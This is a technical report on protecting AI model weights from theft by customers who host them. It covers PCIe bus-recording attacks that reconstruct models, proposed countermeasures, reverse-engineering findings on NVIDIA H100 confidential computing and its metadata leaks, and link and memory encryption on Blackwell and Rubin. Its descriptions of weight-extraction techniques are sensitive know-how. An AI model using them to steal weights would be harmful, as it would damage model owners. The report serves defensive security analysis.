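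No published study appears to have repeated the physical recording on a newer link or with a language model. The closest is an emulation that Jain and colleagues ran to test their own defence, CloakLM. They changed their server's software to log the order, size and timing of every transfer, then generated the PCIe traffic that an instrument would have recorded. From this traffic they reconstructed a small image classifier without loss. They used language models only in other tests. The emulation assumes a complete recording, so it tests the reconstruction but not whether an instrument can keep up with PCIe 4.0.

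In the same emulation, the accuracy of the stolen classifier fell from about 0.9 to 0.5, no better than guessing between two classes, when CloakLM loaded the layers in random order. Jain and colleagues explain that Hermes relies on the layers arriving in the order of the model. But the original method uses memory addresses to trace weights from the calculation back to the transfer, and a random loading order would not obviously prevent that. So the emulated attack may be weaker than the real one.

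Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the commands that start GPU programs could reveal the order of the layers. They expect this to matter little for language models, because modern serving software records the sequence of GPU programs once and then replays it as a whole. That would remove a source of information that Zhu and colleagues relied on. Neither group tested whether traffic captured during start-up, when the software first sets up this sequence, would still reveal the layer order. A thief may not need that information if the model's architecture is already public.

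### The countermeasures proposed in 2020

Zhu and colleagues discuss five countermeasures. Their objections to four of them leave encryption as the only one that would close the gap.

A model owner could move some layers to the CPU so that less information crosses the link. Zhu and colleagues expect this to slow the model significantly, because the CPU computes more slowly and the two processors would have to exchange intermediate results constantly. The weights of the layers that stay on the GPU would also remain exposed.

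Noise traffic has a similar weakness because it hides the useful packets without changing them. Zhu and colleagues considered sending the data from one process (a running program) and misleading commands from another. But each process has its own channel to the GPU, so a thief can separate the two streams. Noise also did little against the statistical method. When Hu and colleagues distorted the measured memory traffic volumes by 30%, the error in the predicted sequence of layers rose from 8% to 16%.

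CloakLM uses noise traffic for another purpose: it fills the link with meaningless transfers to slow an attacker who is trying to read the GPU's memory over the same link. In tests by Jain and colleagues, the time to extract 48 GB this way increased from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. The noise also slowed model loading by about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, or roughly two and a half minutes for 140 GB. It would not slow an instrument that only records, because such an instrument does not compete for bandwidth. It would fill the instrument's buffer sooner, but this is again a problem that better equipment can solve.

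The GPU driver could also change the format of its commands from time to time, which would make knowledge gathered in advance less useful. Zhu and colleagues think this would make reverse engineering significantly harder, but they do not claim it would prevent the attack. The GPU has to be able to parse each new format, and if the driver notifies it of the change over the unencrypted link, the thief can read the notification. Changing the commands also does not hide the weights.

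Obfuscation would disguise the weights as well as the commands. The GPU programs would then have to reverse the disguise or calculate with the disguised values. Zhu and colleagues conclude that this makes the attack harder but cannot prevent it completely. One reason is that the GPU programs' code crosses the same link, so a thief could study how they undo the disguise.

Encryption avoids this problem if the GPU holds a key that never crosses the link in readable form. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* also names encryption as a possible remedy for the Hermes attack. Zhu and colleagues object that encryption is easy to add on the CPU side, but the consumer GPUs of the time could not decrypt the traffic, so it could not protect cards that customers already owned.

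Encrypting the data still leaves some information visible, such as the time and size of each transfer. Hu and colleagues designed their attack for an observer with this kind of information, but they also needed the volume of reads and writes on the GPU's memory bus, which lies inside the package on a data-centre GPU. An observer of an encrypted PCIe link might therefore learn something about the model's architecture but would not obtain its weights. NVIDIA has since built encrypted transfers into the protected mode of its data-centre GPUs.

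## What reverse engineering shows about NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing

GPU confidential computing extends a confidential VM's protected area to include the GPU. The GPU blocks the host from accessing its memory and exchanges encrypted data with the VM over PCIe. NVIDIA introduced the first commercial version with its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100. It has published few specifications, so outsiders have had to work out much of the mechanism from patents, driver code and experiments.

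### Research designs that needed new hardware

Academic designs for protected GPUs came several years earlier. Volos and colleagues built Graviton around the GPU's command processor, which receives commands from the host. The driver has to send every request for GPU memory to the command processor, which records who owns each piece of memory and rejects any request that would give anyone else access to it. The command processor also clears the memory when the owner has finished with it.

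No GPU had such a command processor, so Volos and colleagues used ordinary NVIDIA Titan cards and emulated the new functions with software on the host. Their test programs ran 17 to 33% slower, mainly because of encryption.

HIX, which Jang and colleagues published in 2019, adds CPU instructions that tie a GPU's address windows to one enclave. The CPU then checks every access to those windows against its own record. In emulation, programs ran 26% slower on average.

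Neither design could run on commercially available hardware. Wu, Tian and Kim, in *Building GPU TEEs using CPU Secure Enclaves with GEVisor*, write that current systems could not adopt such designs partly because they require modified hardware. Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) add that hardware changes take a long time to reach production. Both groups proposed software for existing hardware instead.

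NVIDIA designs its own chips and signs their firmware, so it could make the changes that researchers could only emulate. NVIDIA says that by the Ampere generation, which preceded Hopper, it had added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old firmware, and countermeasures against fault injection (disturbing a chip to cause errors). Hopper added measured boot and an on-chip root of trust, the fixed starting point for checking everything else.

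### How researchers examined the H100

A team from IBM Research and Ohio State University examined the finished product. They first described it in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) and presented a revised version, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu and colleagues), at the MLSys conference in 2026.

The kernel drivers, which run inside the confidential VM, are the only open-source part of NVIDIA's software for this mode. The researchers modified these drivers to log their exchanges with the GPU. CUDA, the software that applications use to run programs on NVIDIA's GPUs, is closed source, but it uses a public encryption library, OpenSSL. The researchers replaced this library with their own version to record what CUDA encrypted and with which keys.

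Gu and colleagues could not access the firmware inside the GPU, so they relied on NVIDIA's patents, presentations and forum posts. They label their own guesses as speculation.

### Signed firmware

A server's owner can switch the H100's protected mode on or off with an administrative tool. According to NVIDIA's patents, the setting can be stored in a small memory chip attached to the GPU, and a change takes effect at the next reset. The server's owner can also try to install altered firmware. The GPU therefore has to check its own firmware, and the model owner has to find out which mode the GPU is in.

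When the GPU starts up, three small processors inside it boot one after another, and each checks the firmware of the next. Code fixed in the chip checks the firmware of the first, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), and on some boards a separate security chip checks it as well. The driver then gives the FSP the location of the start-up code for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU, along with a hash, a public key and a signature that the FSP verifies before running the code. That code checks and loads the GSP's main firmware.

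Finally, the GSP checks and starts SEC2, a processor that decrypts data, verifies commands and clears memory. Gu and colleagues could not see how the GSP verifies SEC2, because this step happens entirely inside the GPU. They assume it works like the earlier steps.

Unlike a host with secure boot, the GPU accepts only firmware signed by NVIDIA, so a customer cannot write their own firmware to copy out the weights. But signed firmware can still have flaws. A customer might install an old version that NVIDIA signed before anyone discovered its weakness, and the attestation report has to reveal this.

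### The session and its 44 keys

The confidential VM and the GPU need shared keys that the host cannot learn. The driver in the VM opens a session with the GSP using SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices and agreeing on keys. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a Diffie–Hellman exchange at this point that gives the two sides a shared master secret.

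The master secret yields 44 keys, which Gu and colleagues traced to three kinds of hardware in the GPU:

| Part of the GPU | Keys | What they protect |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | 6 | Commands and replies (2 keys), small memory transfers (2) and reports of memory faults (2) |
| SEC2 | 6 | Data and commands sent to SEC2, with one encryption key and one signing key each for CUDA, the kernel drivers and memory clearing |
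| Eight copy engines | 32 | Large transfers, with four keys per engine |

A copy engine is hardware that moves data into and out of GPU memory. Each engine has one pair of keys for CUDA and another for the kernel drivers. In each pair, one key protects traffic to the GPU and the other protects traffic from it. A thief with one of these keys could decrypt only part of the traffic, but a thief with the master secret could decrypt all of it.

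The keys do not outlast the session. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that shutting down the VM or resetting the GPU destroys them.

### The protected memory and the firewall

In protected mode, the GPU sets aside most of its memory as a *compute protected region*. Gu and colleagues give 90% as an example, which would be 72 GB on an 80 GB H100. The weights are stored there in plaintext.

After a computing unit accesses the protected region, any attempt it makes to access memory outside that region causes a fault. This prevents a GPU program from copying the weights into unprotected memory, where the host could read them. Data can leave through a copy engine, which encrypts it on the way out.

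A firewall blocks the address windows through which the host can normally read GPU memory. It also has to restrict access to the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings and status, because a host that could change certain settings might be able to undo the other protections.

To find out what the firewall leaves open, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that reads the whole 16 MB register window four bytes at a time, which takes about 4.2 million reads. They ran it on two H100s, one in normal mode and one in protected mode.

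| Result of the read | Normal mode | Protected mode |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | About 12% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

Gu and colleagues say in their conference slides that the firewall hides 99.78% of the control registers. That figure is a little misleading, because most of the fields already returned an error or zero in normal mode. A better measure is the number of fields that return a value, which fell by 99.7%, from about 333,000 to 1,042.

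NVIDIA does not document what most of these registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether the remaining 1,042 are harmless. The host needs some of them to manage the GPU. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what each one is for and why it has to stay accessible. Their program only read the registers, so they did not test which ones the host can still change.

A customer can also reach the GPU without going through the operating system. Most servers have a management controller, which is a small separate computer with its own network connection, and many chips have a debugging interface called JTAG. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that protected mode disables JTAG and gives the management controller only basic information about the GPU's health.

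Protected mode also turns off the GPU's performance counters, which record details of its activity, so a thief can't use them to get measurements like those Hu and colleagues used to infer model architectures. A variant called developer mode still encrypts the traffic but leaves the counters on, so a model owner should refuse to release weights to a GPU in that mode.

### How the GPU proves its identity and state

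Attestation is supposed to rule out a fake GPU or a real H100 with its protected mode switched off. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacturing. At start-up, the GPU derives a separate attestation key from measurements of its start-up code and security fuses, and signs reports with that key.

Gu and colleagues describe the check as follows:

1. A verifier program in the confidential VM collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the certificates for its attestation key and its identity key. The driver supplies the other three, which link the GPU to NVIDIA's root certificate.
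2. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could have supplied a false one. It then checks the signatures and asks an NVIDIA online service whether any certificate has been withdrawn.
3. The verifier requests a signed report from the GPU. It contains 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as the firmware or a configuration setting.
4. From the driver and firmware versions in the report, the verifier works out which reference files it needs and downloads them from NVIDIA. It checks the signatures on these files and compares the 64 hashes with the permitted values.
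5. If everything matches, the user can set the GPU to "ready". Nertney and Mandakolathur confirm that CUDA programs can run only after successful attestation.

NVIDIA's patents identify SEC2 as the processor that produces the report, while an NVIDIA presentation names the FSP. Gu and colleagues see no consequence for the user, since both belong to the part of the GPU that the user has to trust anyway.

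The model owner depends on NVIDIA throughout this process. NVIDIA creates the identity keys, signs the firmware, publishes the permitted values and runs the service that reports withdrawn certificates. If NVIDIA's signing keys leaked, the check would be worthless.

The verifier also runs on the customer's machine. The model owner can trust its result only after confirming, through the CPU's attestation, that an unaltered verifier is running in a genuine confidential VM. The GPU's report does not cover this, and an attacker who could forge the CPU's report might pair it with a report from a real GPU.

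### The path of a block of weights

Once the model owner has checked both reports and released the key, the confidential VM can decrypt the model file. A block of weights is then in plaintext in the VM's private memory, and has to reach the GPU:

1. CUDA, running inside the VM, obtains the keys for one of the GPU's copy engines from the kernel driver.
2. It encrypts the block with the key for traffic to the GPU. The cipher, AES-GCM, also produces a tag, a short check value that nobody can compute without the key.
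3. It places the encrypted block in the staging buffer, which the host can read.
4. The copy engine fetches the block over PCIe and verifies the tag. It decrypts the block into the protected region of GPU memory.
5. The GPU's computing units read the weights from there.

Software on the CPU encrypts the weights and hardware in the GPU decrypts them. A customer who inspects the staging buffer or taps the PCIe link gets only ciphertext. When results return to the VM, the copy engine encrypts them with a different key and CUDA decrypts them.

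An attacker who cannot read a block could still record it and resend it later, for example to replace new data with old. To prevent this, each encryption uses a number called an initialisation vector (IV), which increases every time. The VM and the copy engine each keep their own count of the IV, and the receiver checks each block using its own count, ignoring any number sent with the message. A resent block fails the check because its tag was computed with an earlier IV.

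The rising count also means that the same weights produce different ciphertext each time they cross the link. The count must never repeat under the same key, because repetition makes AES-GCM vulnerable. A 96-bit IV allows an enormous number of messages, and NVIDIA's software replaces the key before the IVs run out. Several channels can share one copy engine and its keys while keeping separate counts, so the software also has to prevent these counts from overlapping.

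Encryption would also defeat Zhu and colleagues' idea of recording a large model in pieces. Each session uses new keys, so the thief would collect only ciphertexts that reveal nothing about the weights.

Gu and colleagues directly observed only the CPU side of this path. They substituted a library and found that CUDA obtains and uses the copy engines' keys. Their account of what happens to the weights after that is partly inferred, though it agrees with the NVIDIA white paper, which says that the staging buffer contains only encrypted data. Because their evidence comes from software, a recording of the PCIe traffic with an analyser would be a useful independent check. Someone could load a model with openly published weights and search the recording for those weights.

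### What leaks on the six data paths

Weights are only part of what passes between a confidential VM and its GPU. Gu and colleagues identified six paths and examined what the host can still learn or alter on each:

| Path | What it carries | Protection | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to the GSP | Driver commands and replies | Encrypted contents | Memory addresses, queue positions, sequence numbers and message lengths |
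| Memory transfers with the GSP | Blocks of 8 to 4,096 bytes in the tests | Encryption | The duration of a transfer, which depends on its size |
| Memory faults | Reports of invalid memory accesses | Encryption | A pointer that moves when a new report arrives |
| Unified memory | Commands for managing memory shared by CPU and GPU | Signed set-up commands, then encrypted commands | The set-up commands, their queue data and completion signals |
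| Memory clearing | Commands to erase memory that is no longer in use | Signatures | The commands, their signatures and completion signals |
| CUDA | Weights, inputs, GPU programs and launch commands | Encryption with the copy engines' and SEC2's keys, partly inferred | Largely unknown |

The driver manages the GPU by placing commands for the GSP in a queue in the staging buffer. It encrypts the commands, but not the headers and addresses around them. Gu and colleagues read this metadata from the hypervisor. They could find the queue easily in the VM's large memory because the table that lists the queue's addresses begins with its own address, which makes the table easy to recognize.

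The headers show when the driver sends a command and how many parts it has. Gu and colleagues matched their log against the codes for 1,588 types of command in NVIDIA's developer kit. They report that when a command has more than one part, the number of parts identifies its type with high accuracy. The host could also change the positions in the queue. In the revised version of their study, the researchers warn that this could reorder, repeat or drop commands and so partly undermine the integrity of the computation. They recommend encrypting the metadata too.

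On the second path, to the GSP, an observer can tell large transfers from small ones by timing them. Gu and colleagues recorded all 4,394 memory transfers with the GSP during the life of one VM, and those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes. They suggest making all transfers take equally long or adding random delays. The GSP path carries small transfers that the driver needs to manage the GPU, while the weights go through the copy engines.

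The leak on the memory fault path is minor. The host can see when the GPU reports a fault by watching a pointer in one of the registers that the firewall leaves open, but faults are rare and encryption hides the details of each report.

The driver first sends SEC2 a series of set-up commands, which it signs but does not encrypt because they contain no secrets. SEC2 uses these commands to create protected channels that encrypt all later commands. The queue data and completion signals for the set-up stage are neither encrypted nor signed. A host could use them to direct SEC2 to false commands, but SEC2 would reject those because their signatures would be invalid.

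In the 2025 version of their study, Gu and colleagues classed this weakness as a way to stop the GPU from working, which NVIDIA's protection is not designed to prevent. In the revised version, they treat it as an information leak and a partial threat to integrity.

Memory clearing matters because the customer can reassign the GPU from the confidential VM to a VM of their own. According to NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 deletes the keys and wipes the memory before the host regains access to it. During normal operation, the driver also uses SEC2 to erase memory it no longer needs.

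SEC2 can decrypt messages but cannot encrypt them, and none of the 44 keys protects messages from SEC2 to the driver. The host can therefore alter the signals that report a finished erasure. A false signal might lead the driver to reuse memory that still contains old data, but that data would still be inside the protected region, where the firewall keeps the host out. Gu and colleagues could not find out why SEC2 lacks encryption. Newer drivers have a separate encryption key for memory clearing but do not yet use it.

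The leaked metadata might help an attacker follow what the GPU is doing, but nobody can reconstruct a model's weights from the length of a command or the duration of a transfer. Gu and colleagues recovered no weights in these tests. They write in their slides that the system "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it".

The largest gap in the evidence concerns CUDA, which handles the weights. Gu and colleagues list five kinds of data that CUDA has to protect: user data (including weights), GPU program code, program arguments, launch settings and command queues. They expect CUDA to encrypt the user data and code with the copy engines' keys. They suggest that SEC2 might fetch and decrypt the arguments and launch settings, but they could not confirm this.

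These details affect how much a thief could learn about the model's architecture. The Hermes attack relied on reading the code and launch commands of GPU programs, so it no longer works if CUDA encrypts both. If CUDA left the launch commands in plaintext, a thief might recover part of the architecture but would still lack the weights.

Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, but mention no reply. They argue that the closed components make it hard to judge whether the system meets its security goals. They found no path that exposes the weights, but because of those closed components they could not inspect all the software and firmware that handles them.

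### Which attacks the protection excludes

Gu and colleagues describe a threat model for NVIDIA's protection in which the attacker may control the host's operating system and hypervisor, change the GPU's settings, install other firmware, move the GPU to another VM and place an interposer on the PCIe link. This threat model covers both the software administrator and the link tapper.

The H100 protects its memory with the firewall rather than encryption because the threat model excludes attackers who open the GPU's package. The threat model also excludes attacks that only stop the GPU from working. These attacks pose little risk to a model owner, since a customer who switches off the server only loses a service they have paid for.

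Nertney and Mandakolathur promise protection against "basic" physical attacks, among which they count interposers on PCIe and on the main memory, but not against "sophisticated" ones. NVIDIA's *Protecting Sensitive Data and AI Models with Confidential Computing*, an article for potential users, makes the broader promise that software companies can protect models in customers' data centres "even from someone with physical access to the deployment infrastructure". A model owner should rely on Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper, because a customer with physical access also has the opportunity to carry out the attacks it excludes.

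The H100's protection also has limits inside the server. If a model needs several H100s, the NVLink traffic between them is unencrypted. Software must encrypt every transfer between a GPU and the host that goes through the staging buffer, which takes time and creates a risk that programmers overlook something. Newer hardware can avoid the buffer by encrypting the PCIe link itself, using the IDE and TDISP standards.

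The promise about main memory also depends on the CPU, because only the CPU can stop an attacker from reading the confidential VM's private memory. That memory contains the same keys the GPU holds, and it contains the weights in plaintext before the VM sends them to the GPU. An attacker who could read it could use the keys to decrypt a recording of the PCIe traffic, or could copy the weights directly.

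## What the specifications for encrypted accelerator links require and what ships

The H100 protects its PCIe link largely in software. A program in the confidential VM encrypts each block of weights and writes it to a staging buffer, where the GPU reads it. The PCIe standard now includes hardware encryption for the link, so that the GPU can read the VM's private memory directly. A model that needs several GPUs also depends on links that the PCIe standard does not cover, such as NVLink and the network between servers.

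### What a protected link needs

The customer controls the host's software and can attach instruments and devices to its links. The requirements for a protected link follow from what the customer could otherwise do:

| Requirement | What the customer could do without it |
|---|---|
| Authentication of both ends | Pose as the GPU and receive the weights |
| Fresh keys for every session | Use one stolen key to decrypt recordings of earlier sessions |
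| Encryption | Record the weights with a PCIe analyser |
| Integrity protection | Alter a command on its way to the GPU |
| Replay protection | Resend an old message that the receiver would accept as new |
| Control over which devices reach protected memory | Plug in another device that reads the VM's memory |
| Attestation of every device that holds weights | Slip one unprotected GPU in among several protected ones |

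The GPU proves its identity to the VM with a key installed at the factory. The VM proves its identity to the model owner through the CPU's attestation. To protect the weights, the GPU does not need to verify which VM it serves, because a fake VM never receives the decryption key and so has no weights to send.

Control over devices matters most when a device can read the VM's memory directly. When data passes through a staging buffer, the CPU blocks every device from private memory, and a rogue device can read only the ciphertext in the buffer. Direct access requires the CPU to open private memory to the GPU, so encrypting the link would not protect against a device that the customer had substituted for the GPU.

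### How SPDM, IDE and TDISP divide the work

Three protocols share these tasks. SPDM handles identity and keys. The device presents its certificates and signed measurements of its firmware, and the two sides agree on session keys. NVIDIA's driver already uses SPDM to open a session with the H100.

With IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption), hardware in the CPU's PCIe port and in the device encrypts the packets that pass between them, and the receiver can detect altered or repeated packets.

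TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol), a chapter of the PCIe specification, defines the states a device interface goes through before a confidential VM admits it to the VM's trusted area. The VM admits a single interface rather than the whole device because one card can present several virtual devices to different VMs.

Gu and colleagues describe two trusted components that run these protocols. The TEE Security Manager (TSM) runs on the host, and the Device Security Manager (DSM) runs inside the device. On AMD servers, the TSM is firmware in a security coprocessor. On Intel servers, it is software that runs in a protected mode of the CPU.

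The host's Linux system could run SPDM and install the IDE keys without a TSM, but the customer controls that system and could then learn the keys. The VM would also have no trustworthy source of information about the device.

### One GPU from connection to admission

AMD's Linux patches *PCI/TSM: Enabling core infrastructure* (2025) describe how a server sets up an encrypted link. Gu and colleagues explain the checks that follow, and the Linux kernel's *PCI/TSM* notes cover the last step. Together they give this sequence for a GPU on an AMD server:

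1. The server starts Linux, and a driver registers the security coprocessor as the TSM. Linux then lists the devices that support TDISP.
2. The administrator orders the TSM to connect to the GPU. The TSM opens an SPDM session with the GPU's DSM, while the host merely passes their messages along.
3. IDE starts encrypting the traffic between the CPU's PCIe port and the GPU. The administrator can check that both ends report a secure link.
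4. The hypervisor assigns the GPU to a confidential VM. The GPU's interface enters the LOCKED state, in which the host can no longer change its configuration unnoticed.
5. The VM obtains the GPU's certificates, its firmware measurements and a report on the interface. Software in the VM compares the measurements with the manufacturer's reference values.
6. If the evidence is acceptable, the VM requests a change from LOCKED to RUN. The GPU can now reach the VM's private memory.

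The customer's administrator controls the early steps and could leave out the encryption or offer a different device. The protection therefore depends on software in the VM that rejects the device in either case. The model owner has to confirm through the CPU's attestation that the VM contains this software before releasing the key.

### Reaching private memory without a staging buffer

Intel's version of this technology is TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO. Both rely on the IOMMU, the part of the CPU that checks which memory addresses a device may use. Under TDX Connect, Intel's trusted software sets up the address translations that lead to private memory, and the IOMMU enforces them. PCIe packets from a trusted device carry a mark called the T-bit. Under SEV-TIO, the IOMMU consults a table of each device's security attributes.

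The weights then take a shorter path. The VM decrypts the model file in its private memory, and the GPU reads the weights directly from there. The CPU decrypts the data as it arrives from the memory chips, and the PCIe port encrypts it again for the link. Someone who taps the memory bus or the PCIe link records only ciphertext.

Direct access avoids the overhead of software encryption and the risk that developers leave some data unprotected. It might also remove some of the leaks that Gu and colleagues found in the H100's command queues. If the queues moved to private memory, the hypervisor could no longer read the addresses and message lengths in them.

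The disadvantage is that the VM has to trust the GPU more. With a staging buffer, a GPU with faulty firmware can read only what the VM sends it. An admitted GPU can read any private memory the VM has opened to it, which might include other secrets. This makes little difference for the weights, because the GPU receives them either way.

Nertney and Mandakolathur note that the CPU and GPU must both support TDISP and IDE, and that any PCIe switch between them must let IDE traffic through. Servers with eight GPUs often contain such switches. The revision of the standard also matters, so a model owner should check which corrections from its publisher, PCI-SIG, the chips include.

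### What NVIDIA's drivers and Linux supported by mid-2026

Nertney and Mandakolathur's August 2025 white paper lists IDE and TDISP as an alternative to staging buffers on Blackwell GPUs if the CPU, firmware and driver support them, but a later passage places this option "in the future".

NVIDIA's release notes for driver 580 still describe a staging buffer in the single-GPU modes of both Hopper and Blackwell. According to Gu and colleagues, that was also true of driver 590.

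In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) used driver 595 on a server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs. They recorded the calls to OpenSSL on the CPU while data moved from a GPU to the VM. For 8.25 GiB of data, they counted 17,505 decryption calls that handled 8.44 GiB in total. Each call covered about 517 KB, which matches the size of the staging buffer.

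If IDE had protected the link, hardware would have done this work and the calls would not have appeared. The test machine ran Linux 7.0, so the support Linux had gained by then did not change how NVIDIA's driver moved data.

Linux first supported PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, released in February 2026. Giving a device access to private memory requires further changes in both the host and the VM. AMD's developers posted patches for the VM that same month, titled *Implement SEV-TIO PCIe TDISP (phase2)*.

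Intel's support was at an earlier stage. In March, Xu (2026) proposed 31 patches for TDX Connect in *PCIe Link Encryption Establishment via TDX platform services*. They cover only link encryption, which Xu describes as a prerequisite for assigning trusted devices. Xu aimed for Linux 7.1 but called that target "quite aggressive". A reviewer was still suggesting corrections to one patch, apparently in July, so the series probably missed its target.

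A vendor could add TDX Connect to its own modified version of Linux, so a server maker does not have to wait for the standard version to support it. NVIDIA's notes for driver 580 list a vendor's modified Linux 6.12 for hosts with Intel CPUs. But the GPU driver would also have to use TDX Connect.

Until then, software encrypts the weights before they cross the PCIe link, but metadata still leaks. A model owner who orders a server after mid-2026 should ask whether its CPU, switches, GPU and driver support TDISP together.

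### NVLink from Hopper to Rubin

PCIe encryption ends at the GPU, so NVLink needs its own. What NVIDIA offers depends on the generation:

| Hardware | Size of the protected area | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single-GPU mode | One GPU per confidential VM | None |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe mode | Eight GPUs and four switches in one confidential VM | Unencrypted on NVLink |
| Blackwell, HGX B200 and B300 | Up to eight GPUs in one confidential VM | Encrypted on NVLink |
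| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack | Protected, according to NVIDIA |

#### Hopper

NVIDIA's original design for Hopper included encryption between GPUs. Gu and colleagues describe a scheme in which one GPU encrypts the data and writes it to the small unprotected part of its memory. The other GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it into its own protected region. Each pair of GPUs needs its own keys, and a server with eight GPUs has 28 pairs.

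NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode leaves out NVLink encryption to improve performance, according to the company's announcement of the mode's general release. Because traffic passes through the NVLink switches in plaintext, attestation in this mode covers the switches as well as the GPUs. All eight GPUs belong to the same VM, so the customer cannot hold one back to spy on the others.

The customer could still try to tap the NVLink connections. This should be harder than tapping PCIe, because NVLink is proprietary and runs across a dense circuit board. But these are only practical obstacles, and a model owner cannot measure how long they would delay a determined customer.

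Such a tap would expose the weights only if the loading software passes them from one GPU to another. In a confidential VM, the model owner can require a loader that sends each GPU its share of the weights over the encrypted PCIe link, and can verify through attestation that this loader is used.

The intermediate results would still cross NVLink in plaintext. Someone who saw the complete inputs and outputs of a layer that only multiplies and adds could in principle solve for its weights, given enough examples. Software usually splits a model so that several operations, some of them non-linear, lie between two transfers, which makes this calculation much harder.

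NVIDIA still supports Protected PCIe. Its *Release Notes* for the first general version of its confidential containers, a system for running protected workloads, list the mode for the H100 and H200. They also describe the system as a way to protect model owners' intellectual property on untrusted machines. A contract that promises only "confidential computing" on eight GPUs might therefore allow plaintext traffic over NVLink.

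#### Blackwell

Blackwell GPUs have dedicated hardware for NVLink encryption, which they need because of the link's speed. VentureBeat reports a bandwidth of 1.8 TB per second per GPU, while Asad and Grunseid found that one CPU core can encrypt at most about 14 GB per second.

Software support for encrypted NVLink arrived after the hardware. In a discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reported that NVLink did not appear in a confidential VM with eight GPUs. The respondent promised B200 support in a later release. By August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur had listed a mode with encrypted NVLink for up to eight GPUs. NVIDIA confirmed the same limit in 2026 for servers with the B200 and the newer B300.

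Asad and Grunseid used this mode on eight B200s, so it works outside NVIDIA's own laboratories. They measured its effect on performance and said they did not check its security. Transfers between GPUs were slower with protection on, which is consistent with encryption but does not prove that a tap on the link would record ciphertext.

Asad and Grunseid also found that protected mode blocks multicast, in which an NVLink switch delivers the same data to several GPUs at once. This would fit a design with different keys for each pair of GPUs, since only one receiver could decrypt a message that the switch copied to several. They do not give that explanation.

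Eight GPUs are enough for many large models. A B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so eight have 1,464 GB. Llama 3.1 405B would take 810 GB at two bytes per weight, leaving the rest for the data of users' requests. A model with a trillion weights would fit only at about one byte per weight.

#### Rubin

NVIDIA's Rubin generation extends protection to a whole rack, which NVIDIA's product overview describes as a single security domain of 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs and the connections between them. NVIDIA announced this in January 2026 as the "first rack-scale trusted execution environment", which implies that a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs does not form one.

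NVIDIA's Vera CPUs connect to the GPUs through another NVIDIA link, NVLink-C2C. IDE and TDISP are PCIe standards, so support for them would not show how NVIDIA protects this link. The product overview includes the link in the protected domain but does not explain how the encryption works or who holds the keys.

By the end of August 2026, NVIDIA reported Vera Rubin racks running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. NVIDIA's overview also lists Rubin among the platforms that support confidential computing, but a rack can run without being in protected mode. In April, Google announced its Rubin machines alongside confidential products that used Blackwell, according to IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026).

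For now, NVIDIA's own claims are the only evidence for the rack-scale protection. Outsiders have analyzed the H100's software and measured the B200, and a model owner should want similar work on Rubin before relying on it to protect a model from a customer with physical access.

In October 2026, NVIDIA added Confidential Bare Metal, an option that doesn't use a virtual machine. Jiemian News's *NVIDIA expands confidential computing services* (2026, in Chinese) reports that it lets developers of frontier models run them on dedicated servers in other companies' data centres. According to NVIDIA, the model owner operates and verifies the whole environment, which changes who administers the host. The customer can still open the case, so the model owner needs to find out how the server protects its main memory and links without a confidential VM.

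### Whether Blackwell encrypts its memory

Once the links are encrypted, the GPU's memory (HBM) is the main place where the weights might remain in plaintext. *Confidential LLM Inference* states that the B100 encrypts its HBM, while Jain and colleagues write that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs only control access to theirs. The first claim has weaker support, because the paper gives no source for it and its experiments used an H100.

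NVIDIA's white paper is unclear about whether the GPU encrypts its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In one passage, Nertney and Mandakolathur write that data moves into the GPU's protected memory, where the GPU decrypts and authenticates it before processing. That suggests HBM holds plaintext. Elsewhere they mention keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories". This could mean that the GPU encrypts its memory, or it could loosely describe encrypting data on its way there.

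The white paper lists NVLink encryption and support for IDE and TDISP as Blackwell's improvements over Hopper, but it doesn't mention memory encryption. This omission suggests that Blackwell didn't add it, since NVIDIA would have every reason to advertise the feature.

Performance tests cannot show whether protected mode encrypts GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid found that protected mode left the GPU's computing speed and usable memory almost unchanged. That would be expected without memory encryption, but fast encryption hardware might also have no noticeable effect. They did not test the memory itself. They write in their introduction that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but their detailed list of what protected mode encrypts includes only the PCIe copies, the command channel and NVLink.

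NVIDIA's description of Rubin is no clearer. In the overview, NVIDIA promises protection for "GPU execution, memory, and register states", which could mean only a firewall that controls access.

NVIDIA's documents do not settle whether GPU memory is encrypted, though on Blackwell it is more likely to be plaintext. For HBM, encryption matters mainly against an attacker with a chip laboratory, because the memory sits inside the GPU's package.

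Memory encryption matters more for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card that also supports confidential computing, because its GDDR7 memory chips sit on the circuit board beside the processor. If these chips hold plaintext, a customer could try to probe their connections to the processor without opening a chip package. Before sending weights to such a card, a model owner should ask NVIDIA to state in writing whether its memory is encrypted.

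### Accelerators from other companies

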